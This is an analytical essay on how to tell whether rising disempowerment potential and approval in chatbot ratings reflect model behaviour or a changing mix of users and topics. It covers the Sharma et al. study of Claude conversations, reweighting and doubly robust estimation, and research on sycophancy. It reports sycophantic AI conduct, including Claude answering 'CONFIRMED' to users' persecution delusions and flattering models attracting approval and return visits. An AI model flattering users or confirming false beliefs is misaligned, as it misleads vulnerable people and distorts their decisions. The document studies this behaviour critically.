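In their study of disempowerment potential (January 2026, later at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026), Sharma and colleagues had to separate a trend from changes in the mix of conversations. They mainly measured the share of conversations in which a classifier found moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

This outcome depends heavily on topic. In the 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, the share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall share would rise by about 0.8 percentage points even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

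To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 from every month except the last, which was incomplete. Taking the same number from each month makes the monthly figures about equally precise but does not keep the topics constant, so the researchers also had a model label each interaction's topics, using 20 categories.

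A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Every month's conversations went through the same system and prompts, so a change of classifier can't have caused the trend.

The classifiers still made errors. In a check of 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 matched the human rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The trend counts ratings of moderate or higher, so a one-level error affects it when mild is mistaken for moderate or the reverse. In a separate check, the screening model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Errors like these could distort the trend if they became more common over time, or if more conversations fell near the boundary between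 mild and moderate.

The sample also differs from ordinary traffic. The screening model kept about 22% of rated conversations in that check but 7% of the December traffic. The levels in the rated data therefore don't apply to Claude's users as a whole, and the trend may not either.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The mix of conversations also shifted toward topics with more disempowerment potential, as software development's share fell and the shares of all six topics with the most potential grew. But disempowerment potential also became more common within those six topics, following a pattern similar to the full sample's.

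Sharma and colleagues conclude that the changing mix of topics can't explain the trend by itself. This is reasonable, because if only the topic shares had changed, the rates within topics would have stayed level. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the overall rise came from the changing mix. To measure that, they would have had to standardise each month to a reference mix, such as that of October 2024.

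Standardising would have been harder because the researchers' labels could assign several topics to one interaction. In Anthropic's chart of the December data, the five most common topics add up to about 135% of conversations. The researchers would first have had to give each interaction a single main topic or treat each combination of topics as a stratum.

### Shifts among the six topics

Pooling six topics can hide a shift among them. Suppose half the conversations in a pool are about relationships and half are about health, with rates of 8% and 5%. The pooled rate is 6.5%. If conversations about relationships grow to three quarters of the pool, the pooled rate rises to 7.25%, even though neither topic's rate has changed. But the pooled rate can't exceed 8%, so a shift between two such topics could never double it.

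The trend also seems to hold within each topic. Appendix E of the study plots the six topics separately, and according to Anthropic, the direction is consistent across them. Rates are highest for mental health and personal relationships.

Appendix F provides further evidence, although Sharma and colleagues compiled it for another purpose. They wanted to know whether a topic becomes more popular when conversations about it become more disempowering, as it might if users prefer such conversations. For each topic, they correlated its monthly share of interactions with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential over about 14 months:

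| Topic | Correlation between share and rate |
|---|---|
| Mental health and psychology | 0.92 |
| Healthcare, medicine and wellness | 0.87 |
| Personal relationships | 0.83 |
| Creative writing and design | 0.47 |
| Education and research | −0.45 |
| Software development | −0.92 |
| Marketing and communications | −0.94 |

Sharma and colleagues note that the positive correlations in high-risk topics are consistent with users preferring disempowering conversations, but they don't rule out other causes. A simpler explanation is that both series changed steadily over time. If rates rose in every topic, the correlation would be positive in topics that gained share and negative in topics that lost it, whatever users preferred.

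Software development fits this pattern. Its share fell during the year, and its rate was strongly negatively correlated with its share, so its rate probably rose. That would be good evidence against a pure topic effect, because software development is not one of the high-risk topics. But its rate may have been so low throughout that the rise involved few conversations.

Even separate trends for all 20 topics would not account for changes in the kinds of questions within each topic. "Personal relationships" covers both what to write in a birthday card and whether to leave an abusive partner. If questions about leaving an abusive partner became more common, the topic's rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

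### Explanations the study leaves open

One sign of such a change is that more users seemed vulnerable. The classifiers also measured four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but may make it more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Vulnerability rose most, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated interactions showed it at a moderate level.

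Sharma and colleagues consider three reasons for this:

- People may have become more vulnerable in their lives. The researchers think this unlikely, because they wouldn't expect vulnerability in the population to follow such a clear trend.
- Users may have become more willing to disclose their problems as they got used to Claude.
- The people who leave ratings may have changed. More vulnerable users may have started rating conversations, or better models may have given other users fewer basic failures to complain about.

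The data can't distinguish these possibilities. Comparing only conversations with the same level of vulnerability is a flawed way to separate them, because the classifier infers vulnerability from what users write, and people may confide more in a model that responds warmly.

The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 is another possible cause, but the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues argue that they would expect a sudden increase if the release alone had caused it. They also point out that a release can attract different users, change who leaves ratings and alter how people behave, so its effect may not come from the model's answers.

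Other figures in the study are also evidence against blaming Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 alone. In mid-December 2025, the two models together handled only about 0.6% of Claude.ai conversations. If they had been the only cause, disempowerment potential should have fallen as people stopped using them. Instead, mild potential for distorted beliefs reached about 5% of rated interactions by November. Later models may have shared the same tendency, or the cause may lie mostly with users.

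### How disempowerment potential differs from sycophancy

The rise in disempowerment potential doesn't show that Claude became more sycophantic. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations, although its account of the disempowerment study includes no figures for this.

Sycophancy and disempowerment potential overlap most when a conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The classifier's instructions count sycophancy and failing to correct minor errors as mild potential for distortion, and confirming a delusion as severe. Claude was extremely sycophantic in some conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, answering "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.

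A conversation can also be disempowering without flattery. Under the instructions, the rating for potential distorted actions depends largely on how much users delegate. If someone asks Claude to write every message to a new partner and sends each one unchanged, the conversation scores high even if Claude never praises or agrees with them. Excessive praise for a mediocre poem is sycophantic, but it may not affect the writer's beliefs about anything important.

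The measure includes what users do, so a change in their behavior can raise it within a topic even if the model stays the same. If more people begin asking "what should I do?" and accept the first answer, the classifier will flag more conversations even when Claude answers each question as before.

### Approval of the flagged conversations

For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, approval of flagged conversations was above the sample average of 79.8%. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held across topics, but the timing of the conversations may explain part of it. Average approval was about 77% from October 2024 to April 2025 and about 83% after that, and flagged conversations were more common in the later months. If they were twice as common then, and users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month, their average approval would still be 80.7%, almost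 a point above the sample average. A much larger difference would need another explanation. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations from the same month and topic would remove this effect.

The growth in flagged conversations explains little of the rise in approval. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, a comparison that at least avoids the yearly cycle. If flagged conversations' share of the total had grown by 5 points, and users had approved of them 10 points more often than of others, overall approval would have risen by only half a point. Most of the rise also came before the sharp increase in disempowerment potential. Approval climbed 9 points between December 2024 and April 2025, and only 2 points from then until October.

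Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted. But it was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't know it was false.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed mix of conversations. They created 360 artificial conversations designed to invite a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then scored the replies with a preference model, a type of model developers use to score answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

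With the prompts held constant, this preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, although the thumbs ratings suggest that users do. The model's preferences may differ from those of Claude's users because it was trained to do more than please them. But part of the difference in thumbs ratings may also come from the people and situations in the flagged conversations, which the artificial test removes. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and this noise could have hidden a modest preference.

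## Reweighting: making one period's traffic resemble another's

Strata get too small when a company wants to hold many features constant at once. Reweighting avoids this by giving each conversation a weight instead of sorting conversations into groups. The weights give one period's traffic the same mix of those features as the reference period's.

### The importance weight

Let $x$ stand for everything the company has recorded about a user and a request. If $p_t(x)$ is how common $x$ is in period $t$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how common it is in the reference mix, the importance weight is

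$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

A conversation of a kind that is now half as common as in the reference counts double. The weighted average approval is then

$$\sum_x p_t(x)\,w(x)\,m_t(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,m_t(x)$$

because $p_t(x)$ cancels. This is the approval that period $t$ would have had with the reference mix. In the hiding case, technical conversations went from 60% to 80% of the ratings and get a weight of 0.75, while personal ones went from 40% to 20% and get a weight of 2:

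$$0.8 \times 0.75 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 2 \times 90\% = 78\%$$

Standardisation gave the same figure. Approval in the reference period was 76%, so changes in the recorded mix can't account for the remaining 2 points. In the imitation case, the weights are 1.5 and 0.67, and the weighted approval is 76%, the same as in the reference period, so the whole rise was due to covariate shift.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) used these weights to fit statistical models that would be used on different inputs from those in their training data. Nobody has outcomes for the new inputs in that setting, so the method assumes that outcomes for a given $x$ stay the same. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for survey respondents, warns that reweighting is biased when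 those outcomes change. A company with ratings from both periods is in a better position, because the difference that remains after weighting is what it wants to measure. But that difference may come from the model, from users' reactions or from a feature that nobody recorded.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

If $x$ includes the text of the prompt, almost every conversation is unique, so the company can't rely on counting how often each $x$ occurs. Instead, it can train a classifier to predict which of the two periods a conversation came from.

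The company pools $n_{\text{ref}}$ conversations from the reference period with $n_t$ from the current one. It turns each prompt into an embedding, adds features such as country, plan and device, and trains the classifier to estimate $\pi(x)$, the probability that a conversation came from the reference period. Bayes' rule converts this probability into a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\cdot\frac{n_t}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

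With 10,000 conversations from each period of the hiding case, the pool contains 4,000 personal conversations from the reference period and 2,000 from the current one. A good classifier gives each a two-thirds probability of coming from the reference period, so the odds and the weight are both 2. If the reference sample were five times as large, the odds would be 10, and the second factor would bring the weight back to 2. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) estimates weights from a classifier in this way and makes the same kind of correction for unequal sample sizes.

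As with strata, the features shouldn't depend on the model's behaviour, so the classifier should use only the user's first message. Otherwise, weighting could remove part of the change the company is trying to measure.

The probabilities also have to be accurate, which is harder than guessing the right period most of the time. A classifier that has memorised its training data gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, which make the weights tiny or enormous. The usual remedy is to split the data into parts and compute each conversation's weight with a classifier trained on the other parts. It's best to keep all of a user's conversations in the same part, because a classifier could otherwise learn one person's template as a sign of the period. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users in WildChat tended to send templated, repetitive prompts.

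Some differences between periods have nothing to do with satisfaction. For example, a classifier can identify June's prompts by the name of a film released that month. Requests for a summary of the film's plot then get extreme weights, although users probably like plot summaries as much as they did in May. These weights make the estimate less precise without correcting any bias, so the company should choose features that plausibly affect ratings, even if others separate the periods better.

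After reweighting, the company compares the weighted current traffic with the reference to check that they match. If personal conversations make up 36% of the weighted traffic and 40% of the reference, the classifier's weights have corrected only part of the shift. For a broader check, the company can train a new classifier to distinguish the weighted traffic from the reference. The new classifier should do no better than chance. Checking features that the first classifier didn't use, such as prompt length, is a harder test.

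### Raking and entropy balancing

Raking starts from the totals that the weighted traffic should match and needs no classifier. It adjusts the weights to match one feature, then another, and repeats until all the totals fit. Suppose the reference has 60% technical conversations and 70% from free users:

| Share of weighted traffic | Technical, free | Technical, paid | Personal, free | Personal, paid |
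|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| After matching topic | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| After matching plan | 35% | 22.5% | 35% | 7.5% |
| After matching topic again | 36.5% | 23.5% | 32.9% | 7.1% |

Matching the mix of plans slightly disturbs the mix of topics, so the procedure matches the topics again. In the last row, free users have 69.5% of the weight, and another round or two removes the rest of the gap.

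Raking matches each total but not the combinations. In the reference period, paying users may have had many more personal conversations than the last row shows. This causes no error if the difference in approval between paying and free users is the same number of points in every topic. But if paying users are especially critical of personal advice, the weighted approval will be wrong.

Entropy balancing, which Hainmueller proposed in 2012, extends the idea to features that aren't categories, such as prompt length or the coordinates of an embedding. Among all weights that reproduce the chosen averages, it picks the ones closest to equal. Formally, it minimises $\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, subject to the weights adding up to one and the weighted average of each feature matching its target. The solution has the form

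$$w_i \propto e^{\lambda \cdot x_i}$$

with one number in $\lambda$ for each feature. If every target is the share of a category, raking leads to the same weights.

Both methods need only totals from the reference period, whereas a classifier needs the individual records. A company that has deleted last year's conversations but kept the monthly shares can still use either method. Both make the weighted data match the chosen totals exactly, so a match isn't evidence that the weights are right. Trying to match too many totals at once, such as those for all 768 coordinates of an embedding, can produce extreme weights or leave no solution.

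### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an average noisier, because a few conversations determine more of it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, monitor this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the hiding case with 10,000 ratings, the weights add up to $8{,}000 \times 0.75 + 2{,}000 \times 2 = 10{,}000$ and their squares to $8{,}000 \times 0.5625 + 2{,}000 \times 4 = 12{,}500$. The effective sample size is $10{,}000^2 / 12{,}500 = 8{,}000$, so weighting costs a fifth of the data. The cost climbs quickly as personal conversations become rarer:

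| Personal share of current ratings | Weight, technical | Weight, personal | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 2 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 4 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 20 | about 1,200 |

In the last row, 200 personal ratings carry 40% of the weight. At an approval rate of 78%, an effective sample of 1,200 implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 equally weighted ratings. The formula treats all ratings as equally variable, but the personal ratings vary less because their approval rate is 90%, so the true standard error is nearer 0.9 points. Even so, a 2-point rise since period 1 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

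Weights from a classifier are estimates, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. The company can account for it by resampling users, as with stratification, and retraining the classifier on each new sample.

An estimate can be poor even when the effective sample size is high. Landesberg and Narayan compared five versions of a language-model system on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used one version's stored answers to estimate how well another would do, weighting each answer by how much more likely the second version was to produce it. At first the effective sample size was under 1% of the real one. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The stored answers seldom resembled what the other versions would typically write, and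 weighting can't make up for missing answers.

Their weights correct for differences in answers rather than prompts, and the range of possible answers is far larger than the range of topics. The problem can still arise with prompts, because the formula for effective sample size uses only the conversations in the sample. If a tenth of the reference mix has no counterpart in the current traffic and the rest keeps its relative proportions, every weight is equal and the effective sample size is 100% of the actual sample, even though that tenth is missing.

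### Tasks without a counterpart

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation in the reference mix also occurs in the traffic being weighted. Suppose again that a chatbot gained image generation this year. If the company weights last year's traffic to match this year's mix, it has no image requests to count more heavily, so the result describes only the other tasks. If it weights this year's traffic to match last year's mix, image requests get a weight of zero and silently disappear from the metric.

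The gap is obvious in a list of strata but may go unnoticed with embeddings, because the classifier returns a number for every conversation. Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are a warning sign, and reading some of those conversations usually shows whether they belong to a new task. Overlap can be poor even without new features. In WildChat, prompts from different places had an average MAUVE score of only 0.05, so weighting one place's prompts to resemble another's would probably put most of the weight on very few prompts.

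The common remedy for extreme weights is trimming, which caps them at a chosen value. Trimming improves precision but introduces bias, which can be large. In the case with 2% personal conversations, capping the weight of 20 at 10 more than doubles the effective sample size, to 2,700, but reduces personal conversations from 40% of the total weight to 25%. Weighted approval drops from 78% to 75%, which changes a 2-point rise from the reference period's 76% into a 1-point fall.

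Trimming brings back part of the mix effect. The company can avoid this by also weighting the reference period to the mix that the trimmed weights produce. With 75% technical and 25% personal conversations, approval in the reference period would have been 73.75%, so approval rose by 1.25 points at that mix. This result has the right sign, but it no longer measures the change at the reference mix. Tasks that exist in only one period still need separate reporting, as with stratification.

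### Adding an outcome model

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model $\hat\mu(x)$ that predicts approval from the recorded features. The company trains this model on current ratings, averages its predictions over the reference conversations, and then corrects the average with the weighted errors on the current ratings:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{ref}} \hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j\,\in\,t} w(x_j)\left[y_j - \hat\mu(x_j)\right]$$

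Here $y_j$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Suppose that in the hiding case the model predicts 86% approval for personal conversations instead of the true 90%. The average prediction for the reference mix is then 76.4%. Personal ratings exceed the prediction by 4 points on average, make up 20% of ratings and have a weight of 2. The correction is therefore $0.2 \times 2 \times 4 = 1.6$ points, which brings the estimate to the correct 78%.

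If the predictions had been right, there would have been nothing to correct, so even badly wrong weights would have done no harm. If both are wrong, the error in the estimate depends on the product of the prediction error and the weight error. With a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, the correction is 1.2 points and the estimate is 77.6%, which is still closer to the true value than the outcome model's estimate alone.

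Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the method on embedded text from two collections of rated chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, they used ratings of conversations on controversial topics to estimate the average rating of conversations without a set topic. In DICES, they went from conversations with one type of harm to conversations with several. They also changed the raters' demographics and had some raters drop out. The table gives the average error and how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average:

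| Method | PRISM (scale 1–100): error | PRISM: interval correct | DICES (scale 1–4): error | DICES: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.3 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.5 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.7 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights from one model | 0.5 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no adjustment, and its error of 25 points on a 100-point scale seems too large to be ordinary noise. Part of the error may come from dividing by the number of ratings instead of the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate too low when the weights are too small overall. Dividing by the sum is an easy safeguard. The two doubly robust versions differ because one estimates the shift in the mix and the chance of dropping out separately and then divides, which magnifies errors, while the other estimates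 the combined weight directly.

These are simulations. The PRISM ratings came from GPT-5 instead of people, and the researchers generated the dropouts themselves. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the sizes of the errors.

The outcome model can also use a language model's judgment of each answer. Guerdan and colleagues obtained these judgments by asking the model to play a person with given characteristics. This approach needs care when the concern is sycophancy, because language model judges may rate flattering answers as highly as users do. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small number of trusted labels in every new period or user group and testing whether the predictions are right on average for that period or group. In their benchmark, this check flagged a deliberately unhelpful version of the system whose judge-based scores were much too high.

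Two recent papers adapt the approach to comparisons between models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models from human votes and adjusts how much it relies on a judge for each pair of models. This limits the error when the judge is inaccurate or when rarely chosen pairs have large weights. *OTROPE* (2026) uses optimal transport, which matches points in the embedding space so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This avoids estimating how likely each model was to write each answer.

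### Weights for selective rating

The weights so far give rated conversations the reference mix, but users rate some kinds of conversation more often than others. A second weight, the inverse of the estimated probability that a conversation is rated, corrects for this. Suppose 60% of 100,000 conversations are technical and 40% are personal, and users rate 2% of the technical ones and 1% of the personal ones. That gives 1,200 technical and 400 personal ratings. If 70% of the technical ratings and 85% of the personal ones are positive, overall approval is about 74%. Counting each technical rating 50 times and each personal one 100 times makes the ratings represent 60,000 and 40,000 conversations, and approval becomes 76%.

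To correct both problems at once, the company multiplies the two weights, as Guerdan and colleagues do. It estimates the chance of a rating using the same recorded features, in a model trained on all conversations, rated or not.

This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same features are equally likely to rate. In the earlier example, 80% of 10,000 users were satisfied, but dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate. The 80 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down gave an approval rate of 66.7%. If all these users have the same recorded features, the model estimates a 1.2% chance of a rating for everyone, so all the weights are equal and the approval rate stays at 66.7%.

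More data of this kind would not reveal the error, because the same 120 clicks would also appear if two thirds of users were satisfied and everyone rated 1.2% of the time, or if half were satisfied and rated twice as often as the rest. Statisticians call these ratings "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been. Researchers including Marlin and Zemel (2009) and Schnabel and colleagues (2016) worked on corrections for the same problem in recommender systems, where users rate films and products.

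*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* measures how badly inverse weights can fail. It starts from a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, counts a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, and simulates users who rate some of the answers. The weights depend only on the topic. The table gives the error in the estimated share of satisfactory answers, which was really 62.5%:

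| Largest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' rating chances | Plain approval rate | Inverse weights | Model with assumed rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 31 points | 13 points |

The weights remove almost all of the error when whether users rate depends only on topic, but leave most of it when rating also depends on satisfaction. The last column comes from a model that assumes satisfied users rate roughly 7% of the time and dissatisfied users roughly 2.5 times as often. At a largest ratio of 10, the model's 95% interval runs from 38% to 72%, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use for detecting a 2-point change.

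The test is also kind to this model. The simulated users have a basic rating chance of 2% to 12%, which averages 7%, and at a largest ratio of 10 the typical ratio is about 3. The assumptions therefore closely match the behaviour that the simulator produces. The paper advises companies to set their own assumptions from their counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but that requires a guess at how many users are satisfied. Rearranging the earlier formula for approval, with $s$ again as the share of satisfied users, gives the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' rating chances:

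$$\frac{\text{thumbs-down}}{\text{thumbs-up}}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the ChatGPT sample, 86% of ratings were thumbs-up. The estimate of how often dissatisfied users rated, compared with satisfied ones, depends largely on the share of users assumed to be satisfied. If 80% were satisfied, the dissatisfied users rated about two thirds as often as the satisfied ones. If 90% were, they rated about one and a half times as often. If the company follows the paper's shortcut and assumes that half were satisfied, they rated only a sixth as often.

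A better source is a random sample of conversations that people label for quality whether or not the user rated them. The paper suggests using such a sample to check the corrected estimate, since the gap between the estimate and the sample's average measures the remaining bias.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels. If dissatisfied users are always twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, approval rises from 67% to 74%, which overstates the gain but gets the direction right. If that ratio changes, the direction can be wrong. A user who has just received lavish praise may be more likely to click thumbs-up than one who got an equally useful plain answer, and approval would then rise even if satisfaction didn't.

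### Attributing a change to inputs or outcomes

Many monitoring systems track only the inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found just two sources that monitor changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It also notes that performance can hold steady when the inputs change, and can fall even if the inputs stay the same.

The method of Cai and colleagues uses weights to measure both kinds of change. They designed it for errors of prediction models, but it works for any average outcome. To avoid extreme weights, they compare outcomes on a shared mix that emphasises what is common in both periods:

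$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}$$

In the hiding case, the shared mix is 72% technical and 28% personal. The change in approval then splits into three steps:

| Mix | Approval rates | Overall approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | Period 1 | 76% | |
| Shared | Period 1 | 74.2% | −1.8 points |
| Shared | Period 2 | 75.6% | +1.4 points |
| Period 2 | Period 2 | 74% | −1.6 points |

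Only the middle change could come from the model, and it is close to Kitagawa's within-stratum effect of 1.5 points. But the shared mix gives little weight to anything rare in either period. If personal conversations were 2% of current ratings, they would be about 5% of the shared mix, and a 5-point rise in their approval would add only 0.2 points to the middle change. A company worried about flattery in a shrinking part of its traffic could easily miss that rise.

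A difference in an unrecorded feature can also look like a change in outcomes. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, and its accuracy dropped from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. They had left out education, which differs between the states. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the features relate to employment, but when they trained a new model with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. For a chatbot, unrecorded differences in users' mood or expertise could have the same effect.

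Public data on preference votes omit a lot about the voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses about 136,000 votes from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, from April to July 2025, and plots weekly changes in the shares of different languages. The voters were anonymous, so the prompt's language is the only sign of which group they belonged to. An outsider could weight these votes to a fixed mix of languages, but not of ages or occupations.

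When several things change at once, the contribution assigned to each depends on the order in which the analyst swaps old for new. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. With only two causes, the mix and the approval rates, this gives Kitagawa's averages. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same method to a model's performance and computes the contributions from importance weights. If the weights are exact, the contributions add up to the whole change, and a cause that didn't change gets zero. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) similarly splits a change in a single case's output between the inputs and the mechanism that produced it.

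Shapley values are most useful for dividing the mix effect. Suppose that in the imitation case newcomers grow from 20% to 50% of rated conversations. The personal share of newcomers' conversations stays at 60%, while that of established users' conversations rises from 35% to 60%. Personal conversations grow from 40% to 60% of the total, and approval rises by 3 points. If the analyst changes the share of newcomers first, that change accounts for 1.1 points and the new habits of established users account for 1.9. If the analyst changes the habits first, they account for all 3. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, about 0.6 points for the growth in newcomers and 2.4 for the changed habits.

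The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In this graph, the kind of user affects the request, and both affect the rating. No arrow runs from the model's answers back to who signs up or what they ask next, so if people come to the chatbot because it flatters them, the calculation attributes the resulting change to the new users rather than to the model.

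## When the model's behaviour changes who uses it

Stratification and reweighting remove the effect of a change in the mix of users and prompts. This makes sense if the mix changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but if a new version of the model caused the change, the adjustment removes part of that version's effect. For example, a more flattering version may keep users who want validation, drive away people who find flattery tiresome, and invite more personal questions.

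As before, the example starts with 60% technical conversations at 70% approval and 40% personal ones at 85%. A new version raises approval of personal conversations to 90% and their share to 50%.

| | Technical share | Personal share | Overall approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 40% | 76% | |
| New version, old mix | 60% | 40% | 78% | +2 points |
| New version, actual mix | 50% | 50% | 80% | +4 points |

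The 2-point rise is the average effect on the conversations people would have had anyway, so it's the right figure for judging how differently the new version handles a given request. The 4-point rise is the release's whole effect on approval, including that of the conversations it attracted.

For a company worried about sycophancy, the total effect of a model change, including changes in how people use the model, can matter more than the effect at a fixed mix of conversations. Suppose flattering answers rise from 10% to 30% of personal conversations. If personal conversations stayed at 40% of the total, those with flattering answers would rise from 4% to 12% of all conversations. But if more people bring their personal troubles to the model, and personal conversations grow to 50% of the total, the figure reaches 15%.

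The ratings would look the same if a popular video, rather than the release, had brought in the extra personal conversations. In that case, the release would be responsible for only 2.5 of the 4 points, the difference between the two versions at the new mix. Evaluators therefore need evidence about why the mix changed to decide which figure describes the release.

The shares $p$ in the formula for the overall metric now depend on the version, as the outcomes $m$ do. The total effect includes changes in both, while the fixed-mix effect holds $p$ at its old value. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies this kind of dependence for models whose predictions affect what they predict, such as traffic forecasts that alter traffic. It points out that the effect, if ignored, can look like ordinary distribution shift.

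### Evidence that behaviour changes the mix

The best evidence for chatbots comes from a field experiment in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, to one of two personas for 18 days in December 2025. Both personas used the same model, but one system prompt made it warm and empathetic and the other made it concise and neutral.

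After their first session, users with the warm persona started 49% more sessions with social chat, emotional talk or role play than users with the neutral persona. They started 12% more with a task, and the number started with a request for knowledge didn't differ significantly. In first sessions, 36% of the openings that the researchers could classify were social. If later sessions with the neutral persona had the same mix, the warm persona would have raised the social share to about 43%.

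Much of the 49% increase probably came from people returning more often. The share of users who came back for at least one social session rose by only 1.2 percentage points. That could explain the whole increase only if about 2.4% of users had come back for a social session with the neutral persona. The effect seemed to grow over time. The warm persona increased the number of sessions of all kinds by 3% in the first six days, 25% in the next six and 30% in the last six, though the differences between these periods are only marginally significant. A test lasting a few days could miss most of such an effect.

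*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy itself, which the warm persona was not designed to show. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. About 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

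In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,364 people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This suggests that flattery can invite more personal questions, but the researchers set the number of sessions and supplied the topics, so they couldn't observe whether participants would have asked more such questions.

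The trial is weak evidence about who leaves. About 16% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between versions. But participants were paid to finish, unlike ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether participants intended to return. Users in OpenAI's A/B test were reportedly more likely to return daily to the sycophantic GPT-4o, which is closer to evidence of retention, although that version also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

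Some people dislike flattery from chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9.5% of the online ChatGPT discussions it analysed. But people who post about a chatbot's flattery are hardly typical users, and many of them may keep using the chatbot.

### Who stays

Small differences in retention can greatly change the mix of users. Suppose 95% of people who mainly have personal conversations return each month, compared with 90% of people who mainly have technical ones, and no new users join. The personal group grows from 40% to 50% of all users in about eight months. If its approval rate is 15 points higher and everyone has the same number of rated conversations, overall approval rises by 1.5 points without anyone changing their opinion.

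Training on users' ratings can strengthen this effect. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models competing systems in which each group of users moves towards the systems that make fewer errors for it, while each system retrains on its current users. In a chatbot trained on ratings, user approval could play the same role as low error does in that model. People who dislike flattery would leave and stop giving thumbs-down ratings, so the next version would learn from people who like flattery more. Sharma and colleagues mention feedback loops of this general kind as one possible contributor to the trend they found on Claude.

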